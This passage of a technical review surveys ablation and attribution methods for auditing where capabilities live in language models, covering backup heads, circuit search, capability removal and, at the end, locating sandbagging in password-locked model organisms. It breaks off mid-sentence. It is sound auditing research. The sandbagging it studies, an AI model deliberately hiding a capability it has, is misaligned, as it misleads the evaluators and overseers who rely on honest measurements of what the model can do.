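| Activation in the intact model | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient in the intact model | 0 | 0 |
| Effect of ablating it alone | 0 | 0 |
| Effect of ablating it after the primary set | 1 | 0 |

The first three rows are identical, so any formula that uses only those numbers must give b and n the same score. Ablating the primary set changes q to 0 and reveals the difference between them.

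The proof covers only perfectly dormant backups and only those three kinds of information. Real backups usually have some effect in the intact model, and an auditor can also look at attention patterns or at which components are active together.

### Results on the IOI task

Gong and colleagues used the three name movers in GPT-2 small as the primary set and tested whether their method could find the eight backup name movers in the hand-made map. They zeroed heads on 96 prompts, where the intact model had a mean logit difference of 2.57. The table gives the drop in logit difference for three groups of heads.

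| Heads ablated | Sum of separate effects | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Eight backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Ablating the name movers reduces the model's logit difference by only 11%. Ablating the backups together reduces it by 0.30 while the name movers are intact, and by 1.02 once the name movers have been ablated (1.30 for all eleven heads minus 0.28 for the name movers alone). But with all eleven heads ablated, about half of the original logit difference remains and the model still gets 71% of the prompts right, so an auditor who ablated every known name mover and backup would not have removed the capability.

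The next table shows how well different rankings find the backups. The measure is AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen head from the rest. A random ranking gives 0.5 on average.

| Method | Intact model | Name movers ablated | Difference between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ablations | 0.603 | 0.758 | 0.941 |
| Attribution patching | 0.650 | 0.767 | 0.911 |
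| AtP\* with GradDrop | 0.665 | 0.779 | 0.938 |

For finding backup components, the model's state (intact or with a component ablated) matters much more than the choice between gradients and real ablations. Gradients do poorly in the intact model, but taking them in both states and subtracting works almost as well as conditional co-ablation. With plain attribution patching, this takes one forward and one backward pass in each state, or about as much computation as six forward passes per prompt instead of 284. An auditor could use this method to choose which candidates to actually ablate.

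Gradients need a differentiable score for the capability, so they may miss some backups. In a synthetic test, Gong and colleagues varied how much of a backup's effect fell on the answer itself. When only a tenth did, the AUC of gradients taken after ablation dropped to 0.59, while that of conditional co-ablation stayed at 0.90. The test may exaggerate the risk, because the two-state gradients still found the real IOI backups even though less than 1% of those backups' effect, as measured by E, fell on the difference between the two names.

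A shortlist can miss backups even when the AUC is 0.941. Only four of the eight backups were in the top eight, and about six were in the top 20. Dividing the two effects instead of subtracting them raised the AUC to 0.984 and put all eight in the top 20. However, the ratio is unstable for heads with almost no effect in the intact model, and the improvement in AUC was not statistically significant.

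#### Is the test fair?

Wang and colleagues originally identified the backups by ablating the name movers, so the test could favour any method that does the same. Gong and colleagues therefore made a second list of dormant name movers, using attention patterns, weights and direct effects in the intact model. Three of its five heads were also on the original list. Conditional co-ablation found the five heads on the second list with an AUC of 0.983, compared with 0.444 for single ablations, which largely removes the concern about bias.

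The second list also shows that an auditor can sometimes find backups without ablating anything. Ranking heads by how strongly they attended to the right name at the end of the prompt gave an AUC of 0.96 on the original eight, but this method works only if the auditor knows what the backups do. Ranking heads by how closely the size of their output tracked the size of the name movers' output gave 0.93 and doesn't require that knowledge.

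The result did not depend on zeroing the heads, since the AUC was 0.974 with mean ablation and 0.961 with resample ablation. It did not depend on rescaling either, because the AUC rose to 0.983 when the scaling factors were held at their normal values.

### Choosing the primary set

Conditional co-ablation finds backups for whatever primary set the auditor supplies, so a wrong set gives the wrong backups. The table shows how well several primary sets recovered the eight backup name movers.

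| Primary set | AUC |
|---|---|
| The name mover with the largest effect | 0.94 |
| The two with the largest effects | 0.97 |
| All three name movers | 0.94 |
| All three and one unrelated head | 0.92 |
| All three and four unrelated heads | 0.74 |
| S-inhibition heads | 0.69 |
| Induction heads | 0.36 |
| Matched wrong sets | 0.40 |

Gong and colleagues built the matched wrong sets by searching 5,000 random groups of three heads and keeping the 16 most similar to the name movers in depth, damage to the task and size of the change in the output. These groups did worse than guessing, so the method isn't just finding heads that matter more in a damaged model. The wrong sets may have backups of their own, but nobody has labelled them.

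Leaving out a name mover did no harm, but adding unrelated heads did. An auditor should therefore start with the one or two components they are most sure of, not a long list of candidates. Even those can be hard to find, because self-repair makes primary components look unimportant too. Denoising ranked name movers 9.9 and 9.6 far higher than noising did, so a denoising ranking may help identify a primary set.

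### Repair by heads that are not backups

The heads' direct effects show where the repair on IOI comes from. The table gives their total contributions to the logit difference, as measured by Gong and colleagues.

| Heads | Intact model | Name movers ablated | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | +2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
| Eight backups | +0.57 | +1.68 | +1.11 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | +0.39 | +1.16 |

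The eight backups provide only about half of the repair. Some of the rest probably comes from negative name mover 10.7, since a head can repair damage by no longer pushing against the right answer, as well as by starting to support it. Ablating 10.7 raises the logit difference in the intact model, but Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that ablating it after the name movers are gone lowers the logit difference by 0.27.

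Conditional co-ablation is likely to miss such a head because the size of the head's effect shrinks when the name movers are ablated. An auditor who wants to find every source of repair should also check the components with the most negative growth.

Gong and colleagues ablated the name movers and froze eight other heads at their normal outputs, so that those heads couldn't react. Freezing the eight known backups lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57, and freezing the top eight heads from conditional co-ablation lowered it by 0.90. Freezing the top eight from AtP\* lowered it by 1.36, though none of them was a known backup. Gong and colleagues correctly argue that a larger loss doesn't mean a better match to the backup name movers, but an auditor trying to stop a capability from recovering may care more about the size of the loss than about whether the heads are known backups.

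### Backups whose effects barely change

Vaidvanathan and colleagues also measured the effects of backup heads before and after ablating the name movers, and some of their results seem to contradict the idea of a backup. Like head 10.10, heads 9.0 and 10.1 had almost the same effect before and after the ablation, with a difference of at most 0.02. These are three of the four backups that behave most like name movers. Among other backups, however, the effect of head 10.2 grew from 0.05 to 0.31, and head 11.2 went from hurting the task by 0.36 to helping it by 0.24.

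Yet conditional co-ablation put about six of the eight backups in its top 20, so at least one of those three heads must be among them. The most likely explanation is that the two studies measured different things. Vaidvanathan and colleagues used the logit difference, while Gong and colleagues used changes across the whole vocabulary, and almost none of that change was in the difference between the two names. If a head raises the logits of "Mary" and "John" equally, its growth can be large while its effect on the logit difference stays the same.

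When Gong and colleagues used the logit difference, the average effect of a backup rose only from 0.046 to 0.102. A few heads with large increases could account for the entire rise, so the studies may not disagree.

The replacement values also differed. Vaidvanathan and colleagues used activations from prompts with three unrelated names, while Gong and colleagues used zeros in their main test. Gong and colleagues got similar results with mean and resample ablation, which suggests that zeros are not the whole explanation, but they did not try matched contrast prompts. When Wang and colleagues first labelled the backups, they mean-ablated the name movers and measured direct effects. A head's direct effect can grow while its total effect stays the same if later components cancel the increase.

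An auditor can use growth across the whole vocabulary to find candidates, but should then measure whether each candidate's effect on the capability itself grows, because a head that shows only the first kind of growth may have little to do with the capability.

### Results on other models

Gong and colleagues had a list of known backups only for GPT-2 small's IOI circuit. As a wider test in the same model, they froze each head to measure how much repair it carried and compared that amount with the head's growth, using four kinds of primary set and three prompt formats. The rank correlation was positive in 11 of the 12 cases but averaged only 0.12. It was highest for name movers, at 0.20, and close to zero for duplicate-token heads, at 0.03.

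They also tested eight models from other families, with up to 8 billion parameters, on repeated sequences of random tokens. The primary set was the four strongest induction heads. The researchers then used each method to choose ten more heads to ablate with them, and compared the damage with that from ten random heads.

Ablating the heads chosen by conditional co-ablation did more damage than ablating random heads in all eight models, 6.70 times as much on average. The average was 6.86 times for heads chosen by AtP\* in the intact model and 6.59 times for plain attribution patching. These results are weak evidence that conditional co-ablation finds backups in larger models, because ablating heads that already mattered in the intact model also does a lot of damage. Induction may also be a poor task for finding backups, since Rushing and Nanda saw little sign of self-repair in induction heads.

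### Redundancy in sycophancy and vision-language models

Two recent studies describe redundancy in larger models, but neither shows that a component becomes more important after the ablation of another.

*Gotta Catch them all* ablated pairs of heads in Gemma-2-9B-it while the model played characters who agree with people for different reasons. For a character who agrees out of warmth, ablating heads 22.10 and 22.11 together changed the output by a KL divergence of 0.004, although their separate effects added up to 0.019. The paper describes such heads as backups for each other, but ablating backups together should have a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects.

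KL divergence is also a poor measure for this comparison because, for small changes, it grows with the square of the change in the logits. Two heads that add the same change to the logits, without interacting, have a joint divergence of twice the sum of their individual divergences. Two heads that change the logits in opposite directions can have a joint divergence near zero. The ratios reported for pairs of heads, from 0.16 to 1.74, are all within this range. Conditional co-ablation avoids the problem because it measures each candidate's effect starting from the run without the primary set, so the growth in that effect is zero if the effects on the logits add up.

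The same study found other evidence of redundancy. Adding eight directions to the activations of a neutral run reproduced 98% of the shift towards approval-seeking agreement. Removing up to 32 such directions from a sycophantic run had less than 7% of the effect of zeroing the whole layer's output. This suggests the model also stores the information elsewhere. But zeroing a whole layer disrupts much more than sycophancy, so a small percentage doesn't show that the sycophancy survived.

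*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* leaves open whether the 21 heads it studied in Qwen-VL 7B back one another up. Ablating all of them changed 68% of the correct answers, while ablating only the strongest changed 9%. Ablating a single head shifted the margin only part of the way, which suggests that the heads' contributions simply add up, but the study ablated heads only one at a time or all together. Measuring the other 20 heads again after ablating the strongest one would show whether their effects grow.

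## Finding and testing a set of components by ablation

In the model with two routes to a dangerous answer, no single ablation has any effect, so an auditor has to ablate several components in the same run to find the ones involved. Search methods either remove components cumulatively, one at a time, or ablate random sets and then work out which members mattered. Neither approach needs a gradient, so the auditor can score the model with the real pass-or-fail test instead of a proxy.

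### Removing edges one by one

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) introduced ACDC, an early automated search. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, describes its steps:

1. Start at the model's output and work back towards the input.
2. Patch one edge with its value from the contrast prompt and measure the change in the score.
3. If the change is smaller than a threshold τ, remove the edge by leaving the patch in place for all later tests. Otherwise keep it and go on to the edges that feed into it.
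4. Stop when no untested edges are left. The edges that remain are the circuit.

ACDC can detect interactions that single ablations miss because earlier removals stay in place. Suppose it tests the components of the two-route model, Y = 1 − (1 − AB)(1 − CD), in alphabetical order. Removing A and then B has no effect. Only the CD route is left, so removing C or D would lower the score to 0, and ACDC keeps both.

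The resulting circuit, C and D, is enough to produce the answer. But ablating it in the full model changes nothing, because A and B can still produce the answer. One way to find this second circuit is to ablate the first and search again.

If the search had started with C and D, it would have kept A and B instead. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) lists this dependence on order as a weakness of ACDC, along with its sensitivity to τ and its failure to find all the components that suppress an answer. Small losses can also add up. With τ at 0.01, a hundred removals that each lower the score by just under 0.01 can together lower it by almost 1.

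ACDC takes up to one run per edge for each prompt and must search again for each new threshold. Syed and colleagues developed edge attribution patching to avoid these repeated runs. Other methods use gradient descent to learn a weight between 0 and 1 for every edge. Their results depend on training settings, such as the penalty for keeping an edge, but not on the order of removal.

### Fitting a line to random ablations

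Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, tried to predict what any ablation would do to a model's output. They call this task component modelling. Their method, COAR, works as follows for one input:

1. Choose a random subset containing a fixed share of the components, such as 10%.
2. Ablate the whole subset and record the score.
3. Repeat this tens of thousands of times.
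4. Fit the formula: score ≈ b + the sum of wᵢ over the components left intact.

The weight wᵢ estimates how far the score falls when component i is ablated. Unlike the result of a single ablation, it is an average over runs in which other components are ablated too. The table shows the effect of this averaging in three small models when every component has a 10% chance of being ablated.

| | A OR B | A AND B | Two routes, AB and CD |
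|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of ablating A alone | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Weight of A | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.17 |
| Joint ablation | A and B | A and B | A and C |
| Predicted joint effect | 0.20 | 1.80 | 0.34 |
| True joint effect | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All four components of the two-route model now have a weight of 0.17, although single ablations could not detect any of them. The predicted joint effects are still wrong because the formula only adds weights. An auditor can use the weights to find candidates but has to measure their joint effect directly.

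Shah and colleagues acknowledge that a linear formula can't be right for a network whose components interact. They tested the formula in three image classifiers, on subsets they had not used to fit its weights. Its predictions correlated better with the real scores than those of four other methods, including single ablations and a gradient estimate. This is good evidence for typical random subsets, but weaker evidence for a set that an auditor picks because its members might work together, since random subsets will rarely contain that combination.

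The method also takes many runs. Shah and colleagues used 50,000 subsets for a classifier with 2,306 components and 200,000 for one with 82,944. Using 50,000 subsets on 200 prompts in Llama-3.1-8B would take 10 million runs, about 49 times as many as ablating each head separately would.

### Finding a few heads with 100 random ablations

*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* needs far fewer runs because it assumes that only a few heads matter. Compressed sensing is a set of techniques for recovering a long list of numbers from a few measurements when most of the numbers are zero. Here the unknown numbers are the effects of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B:

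1. Draw M random sets of heads, balanced so that each head appears about equally often.
2. Ablate each set and measure the model's accuracy, yᵢ, on 100 questions.
3. Find the effects x that minimise

(1/2M) Σᵢ (yᵢ − β₀ − Σⱼ Φᵢⱼxⱼ)² + λ Σⱼ |xⱼ|

4. Select the five heads with the most negative effects.

Φᵢⱼ is 1 if set i contains head j and 0 otherwise, and β₀ is the accuracy with no heads ablated. The last term penalises every non-zero effect, which pushes most of them to exactly zero and lets the method estimate 1,024 effects from 100 measurements. If the effects are additive and only k of N heads matter, the number of measurements needed grows roughly as k log(N/k).

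The unmodified Llama-3.1-8B scored 78.5% on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. Zeroing the five selected heads lowered its accuracy by an average of 40.6 percentage points over several repetitions. Replacing their outputs with averages lowered it by 36.3 points, while zeroing five random heads lowered it by 6.0. Zeroing the selected heads lowered average accuracy on four general benchmarks by 1.0 point.

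The next table compares compressed sensing with two slower searches in the same model. One-shot search ablates each head separately and picks the five whose ablation does the most damage. Greedy search picks one head this way, leaves it ablated, and tests all the others again before picking the next.

| Search | Ablated models tested | Maths | Code | Swearing | Rhyming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
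| Greedy | 5,120 | −55.4 | −20.0 | −87.5 | −59.3 |
| One-shot | 1,024 | −47.9 | −17.0 | −59.9 | −43.4 |
| Compressed sensing | 100 or 200 | −48.4 | −16.0 | −85.4 | −34.5 |

Greedy search did more damage than one-shot search on all four tasks. You would expect this if some heads matter more once others are ablated, but a single comparison per task can't rule out noise.

The saving from compressed sensing is smaller than it appears in the table, because the counts exclude the search for good settings. The researchers recommend trying 100, 200 and 300 sets at each of three set sizes, which takes 1,800 ablated models, more than one-shot search needs. An auditor would save runs only by reusing measurements or using settings from a similar task.

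#### What the method assumes about interactions

Compressed sensing treats interactions between heads as noise. It uses so few random sets that two given heads are almost never ablated together, which leaves too little data to estimate their interaction.

| Model | Components | Share ablated | Random sets | Expected sets containing a given pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 (COAR) | 2,306 | 10% | 50,000 | 500 |
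| ViT-B/16 (COAR) | 82,944 | 5% | 200,000 | 500 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (compressed sensing, maths) | 1,024 | 2% | 100 | 0.04 |

If either of two heads could supply the answer, compressed sensing would almost certainly miss both. Even a head with no backup appears in only about two of the 100 sets, so the estimate of its effect is noisy. With 100 sets, the method found on average only a third of the top five heads from one-shot search, and with 300 it found just over half. The damage was still large because two heads, 16.21 and 15.13, accounted for most of it. Ablating just these two lowered accuracy by 35 points. Earlier research had found that they attend to the two numbers in an arithmetic problem.

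#### Heads that only seem to hold a capability

Ablating some heads damages almost all of a model's abilities. Zeroing head 1.29 in Llama-3.1-8B lowered accuracy by 81.3 points on maths, 63.4 on code and 37.9 on the general benchmarks, and the model often repeated itself. The researchers removed such "universal heads" from their selections, which partly explains why ablating the selected heads did so little harm to general abilities.

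The result most relevant to audits concerns WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. In Llama-3.1-8B, no search found heads whose removal caused a large drop in WMDP accuracy. In two smaller Llama models, ablating a single head reduced accuracy to chance on both WMDP and MMLU, a test of ordinary academic knowledge in a similar format, but barely changed scores on three general benchmarks. The head probably helps the model answer this kind of question, whatever the subject, so the drop in WMDP accuracy doesn't show that the ablation removed hazardous knowledge specifically.

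### Sets whose removal improves performance

Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026), in *Can Capability Enhancement Be Localized?*, searched for heads whose removal raises a model's score. They first zeroed each head separately on one set of questions and kept the ten whose removal raised the score most. They then tested every pair and every set of three from those ten, which added 165 ablations. For Llama-3.2-3B, which has 672 heads, the search requires testing 837 ablated models, compared with more than 50 million for every possible set of three. Finally, they chose the best set and tested it on separate questions.

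Accuracy rose in all 12 combinations of model and task. SmolLM3 had the largest gain, from 70.4% to 83.5% on arithmetic. Llama-3.2-3B gained 6.3 points on arithmetic and 5.2 on code. The other nine gains were below 3 points, and some could be due to chance. For example, Qwen2.5-3B gained 1.4 points on arithmetic, or 14 more correct answers out of 1,000.

These models had no known reason to hide their abilities, so a rise in a score after ablation doesn't by itself show sandbagging. Nguyen and colleagues offer another explanation, which is that tasks can conflict. Suppose an input U is either +1 or −1, and the model should ignore it in task A but include 2U in its answer to task B. If the model has to treat U the same way in both tasks, it does best by adding U to each answer, with a squared error of 1 on each task. If one head supplies this term, ablating it reduces the squared error on task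 A to 0 but raises it on task B to 4.

Nguyen and colleagues proved that, in a simplified attention model, ordinary training can concentrate a conflicting feature in particular heads. They don't claim that this caused the gains in real language models. An auditor could look for the same pattern by checking whether an ablation that improves one task harms another.

The search is also likely to miss redundant suppressors, because none of them would reach the top ten when ablated alone.

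### Editing part of a component

Whole components may be the wrong thing to remove. Fu, Duan and Cai (2026), in *SCALPEL*, argue that one component often serves several capabilities, and one capability often depends on many components. Their method makes small edits throughout the model instead. It replaces each weight matrix W with

W + (α/r)BA

where α sets the size of the edit, and B and A are narrow matrices that together can change the output along at most r directions. Fu and colleagues used r = 2. They trained the edits to make right and wrong answers equally probable, with a penalty for changing the model's activations on general text.

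SCALPEL was compared with eight methods of ranking components in Llama-3.2-1B. Those methods were tested by adding noise to the ten highest-ranked components. The table shows the comparison with attribution patching, one of the eight. The last two columns give average accuracy on 24 tasks, which was 50% before any intervention.

| Target task | Drop, attribution patching | Drop, SCALPEL | Other abilities, attribution patching | Other abilities, SCALPEL |
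|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 10 | 20 | 45% | 49% |
| Common sense | 13 | 21 | 36% | 47% |
| IOI | 30 | 43 | 25% | 49% |
| Moral reasoning | 22 | 28 | 47% | 50% |
| Analogies | 5 | 20 | 46% | 48% |

SCALPEL removed more of the target ability than the other methods, with less damage elsewhere, on all five tasks. But Fu and colleagues trained its edits to do this, while the other methods only chose where to add noise. So the results may reflect the training more than the small size of the edits. A fairer test would also train an intervention on the components the other methods chose. The target tests were also small, at 20 to 40 questions each, so a drop of 20 points is only four to eight questions.

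Fu and colleagues also found that edits with r = 4 or 8 generally removed less than those with r = 2. They take this as evidence that capabilities occupy few directions, but that doesn't follow, because an edit with r = 8 can make any change that one with r = 2 can. Its weaker results must come from how the training went.

SCALPEL lets an auditor test how separable a capability is from others. It doesn't identify a short list of components to monitor, and making two answers equally probable doesn't show that the model has lost the underlying knowledge.

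### Controls for a chosen set

A search picks the set whose ablation does the most damage on the search prompts, and some of that damage is due to chance. The auditor should therefore retest the set on fresh prompts, as Nguyen and colleagues did, and preferably on a different test of the same capability. Ablating the heads that *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* selected using GSM8K lowered accuracy on a separate arithmetic test by 60.2 points, and ablating heads selected on the arithmetic test lowered GSM8K accuracy by 37.2 points. Together, these results are stronger evidence of a shared maths mechanism than a drop on either test alone.

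Ablating random sets of components shows how much damage to expect from removing that many. The random sets should match the chosen set in size, type of component and layer. Layer matters because some layers are much more fragile than others. All three universal heads in Llama-3.1-8B are in its first two layers, so a random set drawn from the whole model will usually miss them. Comparing chosen heads from those two layers with random heads from the whole model would make the chosen heads look more special than they are.

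The auditor also needs to test unrelated abilities and, as the WMDP result shows, harmless questions in the same format as the dangerous ones. Matched random sets can't replace these tests, because ablating a component that every task needs will do far more damage than ablating a random one, but the auditor will learn nothing from it about the capability under audit.

### Does a set belong to one task?

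Li and Subramani tested for this problem in their study of how well sets carry over between examples. The six tasks were addition, Boolean logic, IOI, questions about the colours of objects, and easy and hard school science. They tested each set on 200 fresh examples. Their measure of a set's importance includes a random control with the same number of each type of component:

necessity = (accuracy without the control set − accuracy without the chosen set) / normal accuracy

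If accuracy is normally 80%, but 70% with the control set ablated and 30% with the chosen set ablated, necessity is (70 − 30)/80, or 0.5. In sets ranked with EAP-IG, heads and MLPs recurred across examples, while neurons were more specific to a task. Sets ranked with RelP showed a similar pattern.

| | Heads and MLPs, EAP-IG | Heads and MLPs, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
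| Share of an example's top units in the task's set | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Extra damage from a task's own set compared with other tasks' sets, in points | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

For heads and MLPs, average necessity was 0.56 with EAP-IG and 0.11 with RelP. The EAP-IG sets would easily pass a test against random components, even though ablating another task's set did almost as much harm as ablating the task's own.

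This is because the sets for different tasks largely overlap. Li and Subramani measured overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of units in both sets divided by the number in either. For heads and MLPs, the overlap between the EAP-IG sets for two different tasks averaged 0.56. The overlap between the EAP-IG and RelP sets for the same task was only 0.23. So the choice of ranking method affected the set more than the choice of task did.

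Many of the components shared across tasks are MLPs. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components were in the EAP-IG sets for all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLPs. The other three were attention heads, and one of these mostly attended to the marker at the start of the text, which suggests a general role. In the two Gemma models, MLPs made up over 93% of the EAP-IG sets. An auditor who ranks heads and MLPs in one list may therefore get mostly MLPs that the model needs for all kinds of tasks.

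Removing the shared components from a set didn't usually stop its ablation from harming other tasks. Li and Subramani separated each pair of sets into shared and exclusive parts, this time counting only components that appeared in every example's circuit. For every task but addition, ablating the exclusive components harmed other tasks about as much as the task itself, or more. Ablating addition's exclusive components removed 95% of the model's accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

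Compressed sensing also found heads that matter far more for arithmetic than for general abilities, so the two studies' results partly agree. The studies also used sets of very different sizes: the top 10% of heads and MLPs in Llama-3.2-3B is 70 components, while compressed sensing selected five heads and excluded universal ones. Some capabilities may have a few specific heads whose effect is hard to detect when a larger set is ablated. An auditor should therefore test the top few components separately as well as the whole set.

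Components can recur across examples without being important to the task. On Boolean logic, the same heads and MLPs recurred, but ablating them did little more damage than ablating the controls. When neurons had to recur in 85% of examples instead of half, almost none remained in the sets, and the sets' necessity fell sharply.

### Does the search find the same set twice?

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) asked how much a circuit depends on which prompts were sampled. They studied the IOI, subject–verb agreement and Greater-Than tasks in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B.

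When individual edges in GPT-2 small were actually patched, the standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often about half its average effect. When edge attribution patching estimated the effects from gradients instead, the standard deviation often exceeded the average, so the estimate adds noise to effects that already vary between prompts.

Averaging over prompts reduces this noise. If the standard deviation equals the mean, the standard error over 100 prompts is 10% of that mean. That is precise enough to identify a very important edge, but not to rank two edges of similar importance. Many edges near the cutoff can therefore enter or leave the circuit by chance.

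Méloux and colleagues measured this by bootstrapping. They sampled the original prompts with replacement to make 100 new datasets, and ran the whole search on each. They also tried newly generated prompts and paraphrases. Circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model give different answers.

| Change to the prompts | Average overlap between circuits (Jaccard) | Circuit error |
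|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | 0.561 | 44% |
| New prompts of the same kind | 0.790 | 30% |
| Paraphrases | 0.799 | 15% |

Two circuits of 20 edges with an overlap of 0.561 share about 14 edges. Resampling the same prompts changes the circuit more than using new ones. One likely reason is that a bootstrap sample repeats some prompts and omits others, so it contains only about 63% of the originals. The rows also aren't fully comparable, because the paraphrase test left out subject–verb agreement. Circuits were less stable in the Llama models than in GPT-2 small, which is a concern for audits of larger systems.

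The search settings mattered even more in some cases. Méloux and colleagues compared seven versions of the search in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which differed in their gradient estimates, replacement values and ways of combining scores across prompts. They measured how much each circuit overlapped with a typical one. The lowest overlap was 0.071 on IOI and 0.086 on Greater-Than, but on subject–verb agreement it was never below 0.53.

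The two lowest values are less serious than they seem. The IOI circuits had only 3 to 12 edges, and an overlap of 0.071 means that circuits of six and nine edges shared one edge. These circuits also disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of prompts, so none of them explained its behaviour well. On Greater-Than, the circuit with the lowest overlap had 10 edges and the typical one had 28, so their overlap couldn't have exceeded 0.36 even if the larger had contained all of the smaller.

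Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average overlap is above 0.8 across at least 100 bootstrap samples. They note that their measure counts all edges equally, so a changing circuit could still contain a stable core. The two maths heads that caused most of the damage in Llama-3.1-8B are one such core. Recording how often each component is selected would help an auditor by letting them ablate the most frequent ones first.

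If the auditor saves every component's gradient score on every prompt, they can check whether the ranking is stable by averaging different samples of the saved scores, without running the model again. However, a stable ranking shows only that the search is repeatable. The EAP-IG sets in Li and Subramani's study recurred across examples but still failed to isolate a task.

### Training a capability into removable parts

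Developers can avoid the search by deciding in advance where a model will store hazardous knowledge. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, did this with a method called selective gradient masking. They trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and reserved one of the 32 heads and 64 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer for biology. Training treated three kinds of text differently:

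- Articles labelled as biology updated only the reserved parts.
- A tenth of the other articles trained the model with the reserved parts switched off, so that it learned to work without them.
- The remaining articles trained the whole model normally.

After training, the researchers zeroed the reserved parts. The model was then worse at predicting biology text than models that performed equally well on other text but were trained without biology articles. However, training this way took about 5–6% more computation to reach the same general performance.

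The method can tolerate some labelling errors, because unlabelled text on the target subject mostly updates the parts that already specialise in it. In a smaller test, Shilov and colleagues tried to isolate Spanish but left 20% of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they removed the reserved parts, the model was about as good at Spanish as one trained normally on 965,000 Spanish tokens.

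Restoring the biology knowledge by further training took 92 million tokens of biology text, compared with 13 million for a model treated with RMU, an unlearning method applied after training. But the models were too small to test for dangerous capabilities, so these results measure only how well the models predict text.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) adds a small MLP to every layer for each restricted subject. Text on a subject trains that subject's MLPs, which the developer can switch on or off for different users.

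Both methods have to be in place when training starts. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents REX, a method for models that already exist. It works on mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. REX adds eight experts to each layer, copied from the existing experts used most on hazardous text relative to general text. Further training on hazardous text updates only the new experts and the router, and training on general text leaves the new experts out. The developer then deletes the new experts and applies a light round of RMU to the remaining model.

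In Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, the cleaned model scored 80.8% on the biology part of WMDP with the new experts attached and 32.4% without them, where chance is 25%. MMLU fell from 80.1% to 77.2%. Jin and colleagues also ran a random control in another model, Intern-S2, before the RMU step. Deleting the new experts lowered the biology score from 79.4% to 64.3%, while deleting the same number of original experts at random left it at 78.9%. The new experts therefore held some of the hazardous knowledge but not all of it, since the score fell to 29.6% only after RMU.

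The removal also lasted better than ordinary unlearning. After fine-tuning on 250 million tokens of general instructions, Qwen3.5's biology score was 42.8% with REX and 78.3% with RMU alone. However, Jin and colleagues kept REX's new experts attached during this fine-tuning and removed them afterwards, so the experts could have absorbed hazardous knowledge that would otherwise have gone into the rest of the model. Members of the public who fine-tune the released model won't have those experts, so this comparison doesn't show how well the removal would survive their fine-tuning.

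The main benefit of these methods for an auditor is a known set of components to ablate. The auditor can test the model with and without those components, using the same controls as for any other set. But only the developer can apply these methods, and only to capabilities that someone thought to label.

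## Locating the mechanism when a model hides a capability

In the searches described so far, the auditor starts from a high score and looks for components whose ablation lowers it. A sandbagging model's score is low from the start, so the auditor has to look for whatever is suppressing it. Ablating the components that carry the knowledge may not change the output, because the model isn't using them to answer.

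The auditor may also have no run in which the model shows the capability. Noising and denoising both need one such run and another in which the model doesn't show it. If the model answers honestly only when the prompt contains a secret password, an auditor who doesn't know the password can only produce runs in which the model hides the capability.

Researchers study this problem with model organisms, which are models they deliberately give a behaviour so that they can test whether detection methods find it. They can switch the sandbagging off and confirm that the capability is still there, but auditors have no such switch in a real audit.

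### What a gradient on the suppressed run can show

Suppose a model answers questions with two options, and z is the logit of the right answer minus that of the wrong one. The model's knowledge contributes K = 4, and a suppressor S is on (1) or off (0). The suppressor might subtract from the answer:

z = K − 6S

Or it might act as a gate that stops the knowledge from reaching the output:

z = K / (1 + e^(10S − 5))

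The table shows what attribution patching predicts from a gradient taken while the suppressor is on.

| | Subtraction | Gate |
|---|---|---|
| z with the suppressor on | −2 | 0.03 |
| Estimated change in z from switching the suppressor off | +6 | +0.27 |
| True change | +6 | +3.95 |
| Estimated change in z from removing the knowledge | −4 | −0.03 |

The estimates for the subtraction are exact. With the gate, the estimate of the suppressor's effect is about 15 times too small because the gate is saturated. The estimate of the knowledge's effect is correct, since removing the knowledge from this run would change almost nothing, but an auditor would be wrong to conclude from it that the model lacks the knowledge. If either of two suppressors could block the answer on its own, both gradients could be zero, as in the earlier OR example.

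Gradients have one advantage on a suppressed run. The log-probability of the right answer is steep when the model is wrong but nearly flat when it is confident and right. Its slope is 0.88 per unit of z, the log-odds of the right answer, at z = −2, compared with 0.12 at z = +2.

A high estimate only suggests that a component may be suppressing the capability. When the auditor actually ablates these components and counts the right answers, the score can rise by chance. Suppose a model guesses on 200 four-option questions, and the auditor ablates 1,024 heads one at a time. If the guesses are independent, the best of the ablated models will score about 35%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing, so the auditor needs to confirm any rise on new questions.

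### When an edit can undo the suppression

Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, edited a direction in the residual stream instead of ablating heads or neurons. In their causal model, early layers detect the condition for sandbagging, such as a missing password, and write a signal they call the intent along one direction of the stream. A later layer reads this signal and determines the answer.

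To find the direction at a given layer, they ran 40 questions twice, once with the model answering honestly and once with it sandbagging ("locked"). Write h for the residual stream after that layer at the last token of the prompt, and h̄ for its average over the questions. The direction is

v = (h̄_honest − h̄_locked) / ‖h̄_honest − h̄_locked‖

During a locked run, the edit replaces the stream's component along v with its average honest value:

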